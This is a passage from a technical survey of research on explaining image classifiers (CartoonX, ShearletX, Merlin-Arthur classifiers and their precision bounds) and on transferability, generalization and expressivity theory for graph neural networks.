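Kolek kept the rate-distortion principle but changed what the mask selects. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) applied the principle to images, audio and physical simulations of cities. Their method for images, CartoonX, appeared in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). It represents an image as a sum of wavelets and scores each wavelet instead of each pixel. A few large wavelets can cover a smooth area, while fine detail takes many small ones. Because the method favors keeping few wavelets, any detail that remains probably matters to the classifier. The result is a simplified picture instead of a heat map.

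Kolek and colleagues tested CartoonX on two standard classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 100 random images, it preserved the classifiers' output better than the pixel version and other established methods when each kept the same small share of components. In one example, a classifier labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper". The dog looks like a baby in the blurred CartoonX picture, which suggests that the man's pose misled the network. This reading is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Some explanations made no sense to people, and Kolek and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the network used features that people cannot interpret. In a timing test, CartoonX took 45 seconds per image, against 34 for the pixel version and half a second for a common gradient-based method.

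Filling the gaps with random noise produces images unlike any the classifier saw in training, so its reaction to them may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones. A second network could fill the gaps realistically instead. But if that network always adds a car next to a traffic light, the car will seem irrelevant to the classifier, because the second network puts it back when it is removed. Kolek and colleagues chose noise for this reason, and matched its mean and spread to the wavelets at each scale.

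Masking can also create edges absent from the original image, and these alone may lead the classifier to predict the class. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShearletX, which addresses this by using shearlets, since they suit edges better than wavelets. ShearletX also penalizes the total brightness of the explanation, which removes the blurry patches that CartoonX leaves.

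For idealized images with unlimited resolution, Kolek and colleagues prove that masking an image's shearlet coefficients creates no new edges. An edge produces coefficients that shrink slowly at finer scales. Multiplying them by a bounded mask can make them shrink faster but not more slowly, so masking can remove an edge but not add one. Real images have finite resolution, so they also introduced a "hallucination score" that counts edges in the explanation that are absent from the original image. A second score rewards explanations that preserve the classifier's decision with little information. They report that ShearletX scores better than earlier mask methods on both. The theorem rules out invented edges, but the classifier may still have relied on something other than the edges that remain.

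Kolek's later work builds the explanation into the classifier. In Information Pursuit, a classifier asks a series of questions about an image, choosing each one to be the most informative given the answers so far, and predicts the class from the answers. People previously had to write the list of questions by hand, which took a lot of work. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023), Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead learn the list using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They report better results on several image benchmarks than with lists written by hand or obtained by prompting a model. The work appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, and *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) applies the approach to medical images. Because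 the classifier bases its prediction on the answers, the reasons for the prediction don't have to be reconstructed afterwards. But people will understand those reasons correctly only if CLIP's answers match what the questions mean to them.

### A prover, an adversary and a verifier

Wäldchen took a different approach, without Kutyniok, after moving to Sebastian Pokutta's group. Measuring a feature's relevance properly requires knowing how the rest of the image varies when that feature is present, and nobody knows this distribution for real photographs. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) avoids modelling this distribution by training a classifier against an adversary.

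The system has three parts, named after characters from Arthurian legend. Merlin, the cooperative prover, selects a small part of the input, such as a few pixels. Arthur, the verifier, receives only the selected part and outputs a class or "Don't know". Morgana, the adversarial prover, also selects part of the input, but its training rewards selections that make Arthur output the wrong class. Arthur receives no information about which prover made the selection.

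Without Morgana, the system can be accurate and still give worthless explanations. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains sea and sky. If Merlin selects sea for boats and sky for islands, Arthur can classify every picture correctly, although neither feature distinguishes the classes. Morgana makes this code fail by selecting sky in a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to learn to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to select a feature found in only one of the classes.

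Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selections. Soundness is the share for which Morgana does not lead Arthur to a wrong class. Both are easy to measure on test data. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound the precision of Merlin's features, meaning the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. If two classes are equally common, completeness is at least 1 − ε_c and soundness at least 1 − ε_s, then the average precision is at least

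1 − ε_c − κε_s / (α(1 − ε_c) + κε_s).

Here α compares Morgana's success at finding persuasive features with Merlin's, and κ is a property of the data called asymmetric feature correlation. If α and κ equal 1 and both error rates are 5%, the precision is at least 90%. The features then carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1 bit.

### Correlations that defeat the bound

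The guarantee weakens quickly as κ grows. With the same error rates, the guaranteed precision falls to 71% at κ = 6 and 44% at κ = 20. A guarantee of 44% is useless because even an uninformative feature has a precision of 50%.

Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with κ = 6. One class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. The other class has six pictures, each of a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so seeing a particular one reveals nothing about the class. But if Merlin selects fish for the first class and fruit for the second, Arthur classifies six of the seven pictures in each class correctly. Morgana can fool Arthur only with the two pictures that show six objects, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7.

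The value of κ cannot exceed the number of possible features in one input. This limit is roughly the number of pixels if features are image patches of fixed size, but it grows exponentially with the number of pixels if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues could not confirm that κ is small for real datasets, but they conjectured that exploiting a large κ would be computationally hard for Merlin.

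In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) proved a version of this conjecture. He considers a Merlin and an Arthur that work together to use uninformative features while keeping completeness and soundness high. To do this, they need features that occur in many inputs of the right class but are concentrated in a few inputs of the other class. Finding the best such selection is at least as hard as the well-known hard problem of finding the k points in a network with the most links among them. Under a standard conjecture about hidden clusters in random networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a selection within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the most deceptive one, where m is the number of features.

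With 100 million features, m^(1/8) is 10, so the theorem does not exclude an efficient algorithm that always achieves a tenth of the worst possible deception. Wäldchen acknowledges that this could still be much more deception than the measured completeness and soundness suggest. He also notes that the result covers only the worst case, and that networks learn classification well even though it too is hard in the worst case. Deception may therefore be easier in practice than this theorem suggests, just as honest explanations may be easier to find than the 2021 theorem suggests. Wäldchen adds that a deceptive code learned in training would also have to work on new data, which makes it harder to find.

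### Tests and audits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on two small datasets. In the first, a table of census records, they trained the system to accept only men. They let Merlin select only one column per person and penalized it for selecting "sex". When they ignored soundness, Merlin selected "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the system could discriminate without the selected columns revealing it. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to selecting "sex". A larger penalty stopped Merlin from doing this, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, and the system no longer discriminated.

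They had removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. With those columns present, Merlin could use them to indicate a person's sex. The guarantee shows that a feature is informative, but people must still judge whether it is an acceptable basis for a decision.

The second dataset was MNIST, restricted to pairs of digits such as 2 and 4. The guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as expected if κ and α do not undermine the guarantee. The two were close when Merlin could select many pixels, but the guaranteed precision was much too low when Merlin could select only a few. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) aims to scale up the approach by using encoded concepts instead of raw pixels. Its theoretical discussion still relies on asymmetric feature correlation.

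Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for example in hiring. An auditor would test soundness with their own Morgana, then inspect Merlin's features for protected attributes such as race or sex. This requirement is weaker than the algorithmic transparency requirement of Boche, Fono and Kutyniok because it covers the evidence behind each decision rather than every step of the computation. The audit works only if the auditor's Morgana is about as powerful as the company's Merlin. For a table with 14 columns, the auditor can try all 3,432 ways of choosing seven of them. This is impossible for photographs, and a weak Morgana would make the classifier look sounder than it is.

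## When does a network trained on some graphs work on others?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. It can represent atoms and their bonds, or people and their friendships. A graph neural network takes a graph and a signal, which assigns one or more numbers to each node, and computes either a new signal or one answer for the whole graph. Its weights do not depend on the number of nodes, so a network trained on some graphs can run on others of any size. Levie and Kutyniok, and later Maskey, have tried to establish when one can trust the results on new graphs.

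### Filters that transfer between graphs

Levie and Kutyniok began with spectral networks, which break a signal into frequencies. They do this with the graph's Laplacian Δ, a matrix that compares each node with its neighbours. It turns a signal f into a new signal whose value at node i is

(Δf)(i) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (f(i) − f(j)),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, or zero if there is no edge. For certain signals φ, the Laplacian only multiplies the whole signal by a number λ. These signals, the eigenvectors, are the graph's pure tones, and λ is the frequency: it is small if neighbours have similar values and large if they differ sharply. Every signal is a sum of tones. A spectral filter g(Δ) multiplies each tone by g(λ), where g is a function that the network learns. For example, g(λ) = 1/(1 + λ) weakens the high frequencies and so smooths the signal. A spectral network alternates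 such filters with an activation function such as the ReLU.

Levie, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of Spectral Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, pointed out that modern spectral networks use filters that are continuous functions of the frequency, which hardly change when the graph changes slightly. They also pointed out that surveys and research papers had wrongly applied an older objection to these networks. Many researchers thought that spectral filters could not transfer to new graphs, because a tiny change in a graph can change its tones completely. For example, a triangle with equal weights has frequencies 0, 3 and 3, and any signal whose values add up to zero is a tone of frequency 3. Making one edge slightly heavier splits the double frequency and singles out two particular tones, and making a different edge heavier instead singles out two others. A filter that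 multiplies the second tone by one learned number and the third by another is therefore unstable. A filter that is a continuous function g of the frequency is stable, because it multiplies both tones by nearly g(3) whichever edge is changed.

They also proved that such filters transfer between graphs of different sizes and shapes, provided that both graphs sample the same underlying space. Two meshes of one surface are an example. The space has its own Laplacian and its own tones. To compare it with a graph, one samples a signal at the nodes, filters it there, and interpolates the result back to the space. The difference from filtering directly on the space is at most

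D · √n · (Laplacian error) + max|g| · (sampling error),

up to a constant. D is the steepest slope of g, and n is the number of tones of the space up to a chosen maximum frequency. The Laplacian error measures how badly the graph's Laplacian imitates the space's, and the sampling error is what sampling and interpolating alone would lose. If both graphs are close to the space, they are also close to each other.

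The slope D enters because it limits how large the filter's error can be relative to the Laplacian's. Sampling a tone of the space with frequency λ on the graph gives a mixture of the graph's own tones, with frequencies κ. On each of these, the Laplacian is wrong by κ − λ and the filter by g(κ) − g(λ), which is at most D times as large.

For a whole network with L layers, suitably normalized and without biases, the outputs on two graphs differ by at most (LD√n + 2L + 2)δ times the size of the input, where δ is an upper bound on the errors at each layer. With three layers, D = 1 and n = 25, the outputs differ by at most 23δ times the size of the input. The guarantee covers only signals below the maximum frequency, and raising that maximum usually increases the Laplacian error. Levie and colleagues did not know whether the factor √n was necessary.

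Levie and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, treating the pixels as a grid graph. They trained networks at one fine resolution and then ran them on coarser grids. A spectral network lost accuracy more slowly than a non-spectral one of the same size. Nilsson and Bresson (2020), in *An Experimental Study of the Transferability of Spectral Graph Networks*, independently found that spectral networks performed well on benchmarks with graphs of varying size and connectivity. The digit test was favourable because all the grids were built to sample the same square. For a citation network, Levie and colleagues assume an underlying space, and it is hard to check whether two such networks share one.

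### Large graphs as large samples

Most graph networks in use today pass messages. In each layer, every node combines its own value with an average of messages from its neighbours:

new f(i) = Ψ(f(i), average over neighbours j of Φ(f(i), f(j))).

Φ and Ψ are usually small neural networks shared by all nodes. To classify the whole graph, the network averages the final values over all nodes and applies a classifier to the result.

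Maskey, Levie and Kutyniok replaced the underlying space with a graphon, a function W(x, y) with values between 0 and 1. To generate a graph, one draws N random points and joins each pair x, y with probability W(x, y). If W is 0.4 everywhere, each pair has a 40% chance of an edge. In 2021 they proved that spectral networks transfer between graphs that approximate the same graphon. *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2022), by Maskey, Levie and colleagues, extended the approach to message passing and derived a bound on generalization. It uses W(x, y) as the weight of an edge instead of its probability.

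An average over many randomly drawn neighbours is close to the average over the whole graphon, just as a large poll comes close to the opinion of the population. Each layer therefore computes nearly the same thing on the graph as on the graphon. Up to logarithmic factors, the error falls like N^(−1/(2(d+1))), where N is the number of nodes and d is the dimension of the space from which the points are drawn. For d = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as many nodes, whereas halving the error of a poll takes only four times as many respondents. The rate is slower because the result must cover all networks of a given class at once, since training chooses the network after seeing the data.

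The generalization bound concerns the gap between a network's average loss on the training graphs and its expected loss on new ones. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the expected square of the largest gap is at most

(A + B · E[N^(−1/(d+1))]) / m,

where m is the number of training graphs and E is the average over graph sizes. B depends on the graphons, the slopes of Φ and Ψ, and the number of layers, with which it can grow exponentially. It does not depend directly on the number of neurons per layer. Larger graphs shrink the second term, so a complex network can generalize from fewer graphs if they are large.

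Larger graphs do not shrink A, however. For two classes and a loss between 0 and 1, A is about 100. With 100 training graphs, the bound on the gap is at least 1 regardless of graph size, so it guarantees nothing. With 10,000 training graphs, it can fall to 0.1. Maskey and colleagues regard A as negligible because B is usually much larger, but A still means that larger graphs cannot fully substitute for more graphs.

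They computed the bound for networks with one to three layers, trained to tell which of two graphons had produced a 50-node graph. The dataset had 100,000 graphs. For one-layer networks the bound was 0.089 on one task and 0.133 on another. Theoretical guarantees are rarely this small. Earlier bounds were orders of magnitude larger, and they grow with the number of nodes or neighbours. But the new bound still understates the benefit of larger graphs, since the measured gap typically fell faster with the graph size N than the theory predicts.

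The bound also makes the strong assumption that the data come from finitely many graphons and that all graphs from the same graphon belong to the same class. Maskey, Kutyniok and Levie made the setting more realistic in *Generalization Bounds for Message Passing Networks on Mixture of Graphons* (2024; published in the *SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science*, 2025). In their model, edges are either present or absent, noise disturbs both the graphon and the signal, and the probability of each edge is W(x, y)/N^α, so larger graphs can be sparser. The noise adds a term to the bound that does not shrink as the graphs grow.

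They can handle only mild sparsity. The bound improves with graph size only if α is below 1/(2(d + 1)). For d = 1, this limit is 1/4, so the average number of neighbours per node must grow faster than N^(3/4). In a graph with a million nodes, that means tens of thousands of neighbours each, far more than most people have in a social network. In the experiments, the new bound was again much smaller than older ones, and below 1 for one layer. But the task was easy, because every node in one class had the signal 0.5 and no node in the other had a signal above 0.43, so a single node was enough to identify the class.

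### A distance between any two graphs

In *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks* (2023), Levie dropped the assumption about where the graphs come from. He needed a measure of how similar two graphs are, even if their sizes differ, that matches how message passing treats them. Counting the edges that differ does not work, because two random graphs in which each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of an edge disagree on a large share of pairs, yet a network should treat them almost alike.

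The cut distance compares groups of nodes instead of single edges. For two graphons W and V, one integrates W − V over all pairs with one point in a set U and the other in a set S. The largest absolute value over all choices of U and S is the cut norm of W − V. The cut distance is the smallest cut norm obtainable by rearranging the points of V. A finite graph counts as a graphon made of square blocks, each 0 or 1, so graphs of different sizes can be compared. Levie added a similar term for the signals. Two graphs are then close if, after the best matching, the signals and the density of edges between any two groups are about the same in both.

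He proved that if Φ and Ψ vary gently, a message-passing network's outputs on two graphs differ by at most a constant times the cut distance between the graphs. The version he used divides the sum of a node's messages by the total number of nodes. He also extended Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a classical result of graph theory, to graphs with signals. For any tolerance ε, every such graph lies within ε of a block model, which splits the nodes into k groups and has one edge density for each pair of groups. The number k depends on ε but not on the graph.

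It follows that finitely many balls of radius ε cover the space of all graphs with bounded signals. A network's output can vary only slightly within each ball. A large enough training set can be used to estimate how often graphs fall into each ball, which gives a bound that holds for every distribution of graphs. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extended the continuity result to networks with a readout step, which turns the node values into one answer for the graph.

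This generality greatly weakens the bound. The number of balls in Levie's theorem is 2^(k²), with k about 2^(2/ε²). For ε = 1/2, this already gives about 10^19,728. As Maskey, Kutyniok and Levie (2024) note, the resulting bound falls only like 1/log log √m, where m is the number of training graphs. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.38 for a trillion graphs and still 0.21 for 10^100. Under the finite-graphon assumption, the bound falls like 1/√m, so it would be a million times smaller with a trillion graphs than with one.

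A related result on random samples has the same weakness. *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks* (2025) gives a version in which the expected distance between a graphon and a sampled graph with n nodes is at most 15/√(log n), which falls below 1 only for more than 10^97 nodes. Levie's analysis explains why message passing can generalize at all across graphs of every size, but it doesn't help in deciding how many graphs to collect.

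### Sparse graphs

Most real graphs are sparse, and graphons describe them badly. If each of N nodes has three neighbours, the density of edges is 3/N. With 1,000 nodes, the graph's cut distance from a graph with no edges is at most 0.003. Cut distance therefore barely distinguishes a long ring of atoms, a branching tree and a set of disconnected nodes if their signals match. The theorem still holds for these graphs because dividing each sum of messages by N also shrinks the messages towards zero, but it doesn't cover networks that average over three neighbours.

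Maskey, Kutyniok and Levie had suggested graphops as a way forward, and Thien Le and Stefanie Jegelka had already proved transferability results with them. A graphop describes a graph by what it does to signals, for example by replacing each node's value with the average of its neighbours' values. This operation is still meaningful when every node has only three neighbours, however large the graph. Levie's *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) uses graphops to put sparse and dense graphs of all sizes into a single compact space, so finitely many balls of any given radius again cover it. The theory is therefore no longer limited to dense graphs. Compactness alone does not guarantee a small number of balls, so it does not solve the problem of astronomically large training sets.

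### Which graphs can a network tell apart?

A network can transfer perfectly between two graphs because it cannot distinguish them. For example, every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in a graph made of two separate triangles. If all nodes start with the same value, each receives two identical messages, so all twelve nodes have the same value after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later layer. Any message-passing network therefore gives both graphs the same output, whatever its weights, even though only the ring is connected.

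The Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL, makes this limit precise. It gives each node a colour and repeatedly replaces it with a new colour that records the old one and the colours of the neighbours. If the two graphs end up with different collections of colours, they are different. If not, the test is inconclusive, and no ordinary message-passing network can distinguish them either. Stronger tests, called k-WL, colour groups of k nodes, but the computation they require grows steeply with k.

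At NeurIPS 2024, Paolino, Maskey, Pascal Welke and Kutyniok proposed an extension that needs less computation, the loopy Weisfeiler-Leman test. For each node v, the test uses v's neighbours and the paths that lead from one neighbour to another without passing through v. Together with v, a path with r edges forms a cycle of length r + 2, and level r of the test uses all paths of up to r edges. Level 1 already separates the two graphs, because a node's two neighbours are joined by an edge, which is a path of length 1, in a triangle but not in the ring of six. Recognizing the ring as a six-cycle takes level 4.

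Paolino and colleagues proved that level r of the loopy test can count cycles of length up to r + 2. It can also count the ways of mapping certain cactus graphs, in which any two cycles share at most one node, into a graph. 1-WL can count such mappings only for trees. For every fixed k, some level of the loopy test separates graphs that k-WL cannot, so the loopy tests do not fit into the older k-WL hierarchy.

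The amount of computation depends on the number of paths. If every node has at most D neighbours, at most D^(r+1) paths start at a neighbour of a given node, so the method suits molecules, whose atoms have few bonds, better than dense graphs. The corresponding networks showed the predicted counting ability on synthetic graphs, and Paolino and colleagues reported state-of-the-art predictions on several real-world datasets.

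It is less clear that separating more graphs explains the better predictions. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Graph Representational Learning* that ordinary 1-WL already separates all the graphs in widely used datasets. More expressive networks often still do better on these datasets, but on some tasks networks that ignore the edges beat sophisticated ones.

### When more expressivity hurts

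In that paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026, Maskey and colleagues argue that expressivity helps only if it captures the structure that the labels depend on. They make this precise with the tree mover's distance, which represents each node by a tree of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, to a fixed depth. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total change needed to turn one graph's trees into the other's. For a more expressive network, they first add the extra information it uses, such as the number of triangles at each node, so each level of expressivity has its own distance.

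They assume that similar graphs tend to have similar labels, meaning that the probability of each class differs between two graphs by at most C times the distance between them. The error on the test graphs is then at most the sum of three terms. The first is the error on the training graphs, where answers that are correct only by a small margin also count as errors. The second grows with the size of the weights, the width of the layers and the number of neighbours, and shrinks as the training set grows. The third is proportional to C · ξ, where ξ is the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph.

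By this bound, the best network is just expressive enough for the task. If the labels depend on cycles of up to four nodes, for example, a network that also counts longer cycles measures more differences between graphs, so ξ can only stay the same or rise. A network that counts too few cycles avoids this increase but may fail to fit the training data.

Maskey and colleagues tested this on 3,000 random graphs, labelled by whether the total number of three- and four-cycles was above or below the median. All the networks reached more than 99% accuracy on the training graphs. The table lists the networks from least to most expressive, with their accuracy on test graphs in which every pair of nodes was equally likely to be joined by an edge.

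| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9% |
| With counts of 3-cycles | 86.6% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5% |

The best network's success is unsurprising, because it receives as input the counts that determine the label. The last three networks are more expressive but have to learn which structures to count, and this disadvantage may explain their poor results more than any harm from expressivity. It is fairer to compare the network that counts cycles up to length 4 with the one that counts them up to length 7, since both receive the relevant counts. The second, more expressive network did 1.3 percentage points worse, a small effect in the predicted direction.

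Maskey and colleagues found that accuracy on real molecules fell as test graphs became more distant from the training set. As they replaced more labels with random ones, the networks still fitted the training data, but test errors rose sharply. Both results support the condition on the labels. *Rademacher Meets Colors* (2025), which uses a different measure of complexity, also reports a trade-off between expressivity and generalization.

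The bound is around 10,000 on such data, although the error rate it limits cannot exceed 1. Standard bounds of the same type can reach 10^16. Maskey and colleagues report that their bound closely follows the measured gap, but they plotted the two on separate scales, so the curves are similar in shape but not in size. They describe the bounds as qualitative guidelines. Applying them requires knowing which distance matches the labels, which nobody knows for most real tasks.
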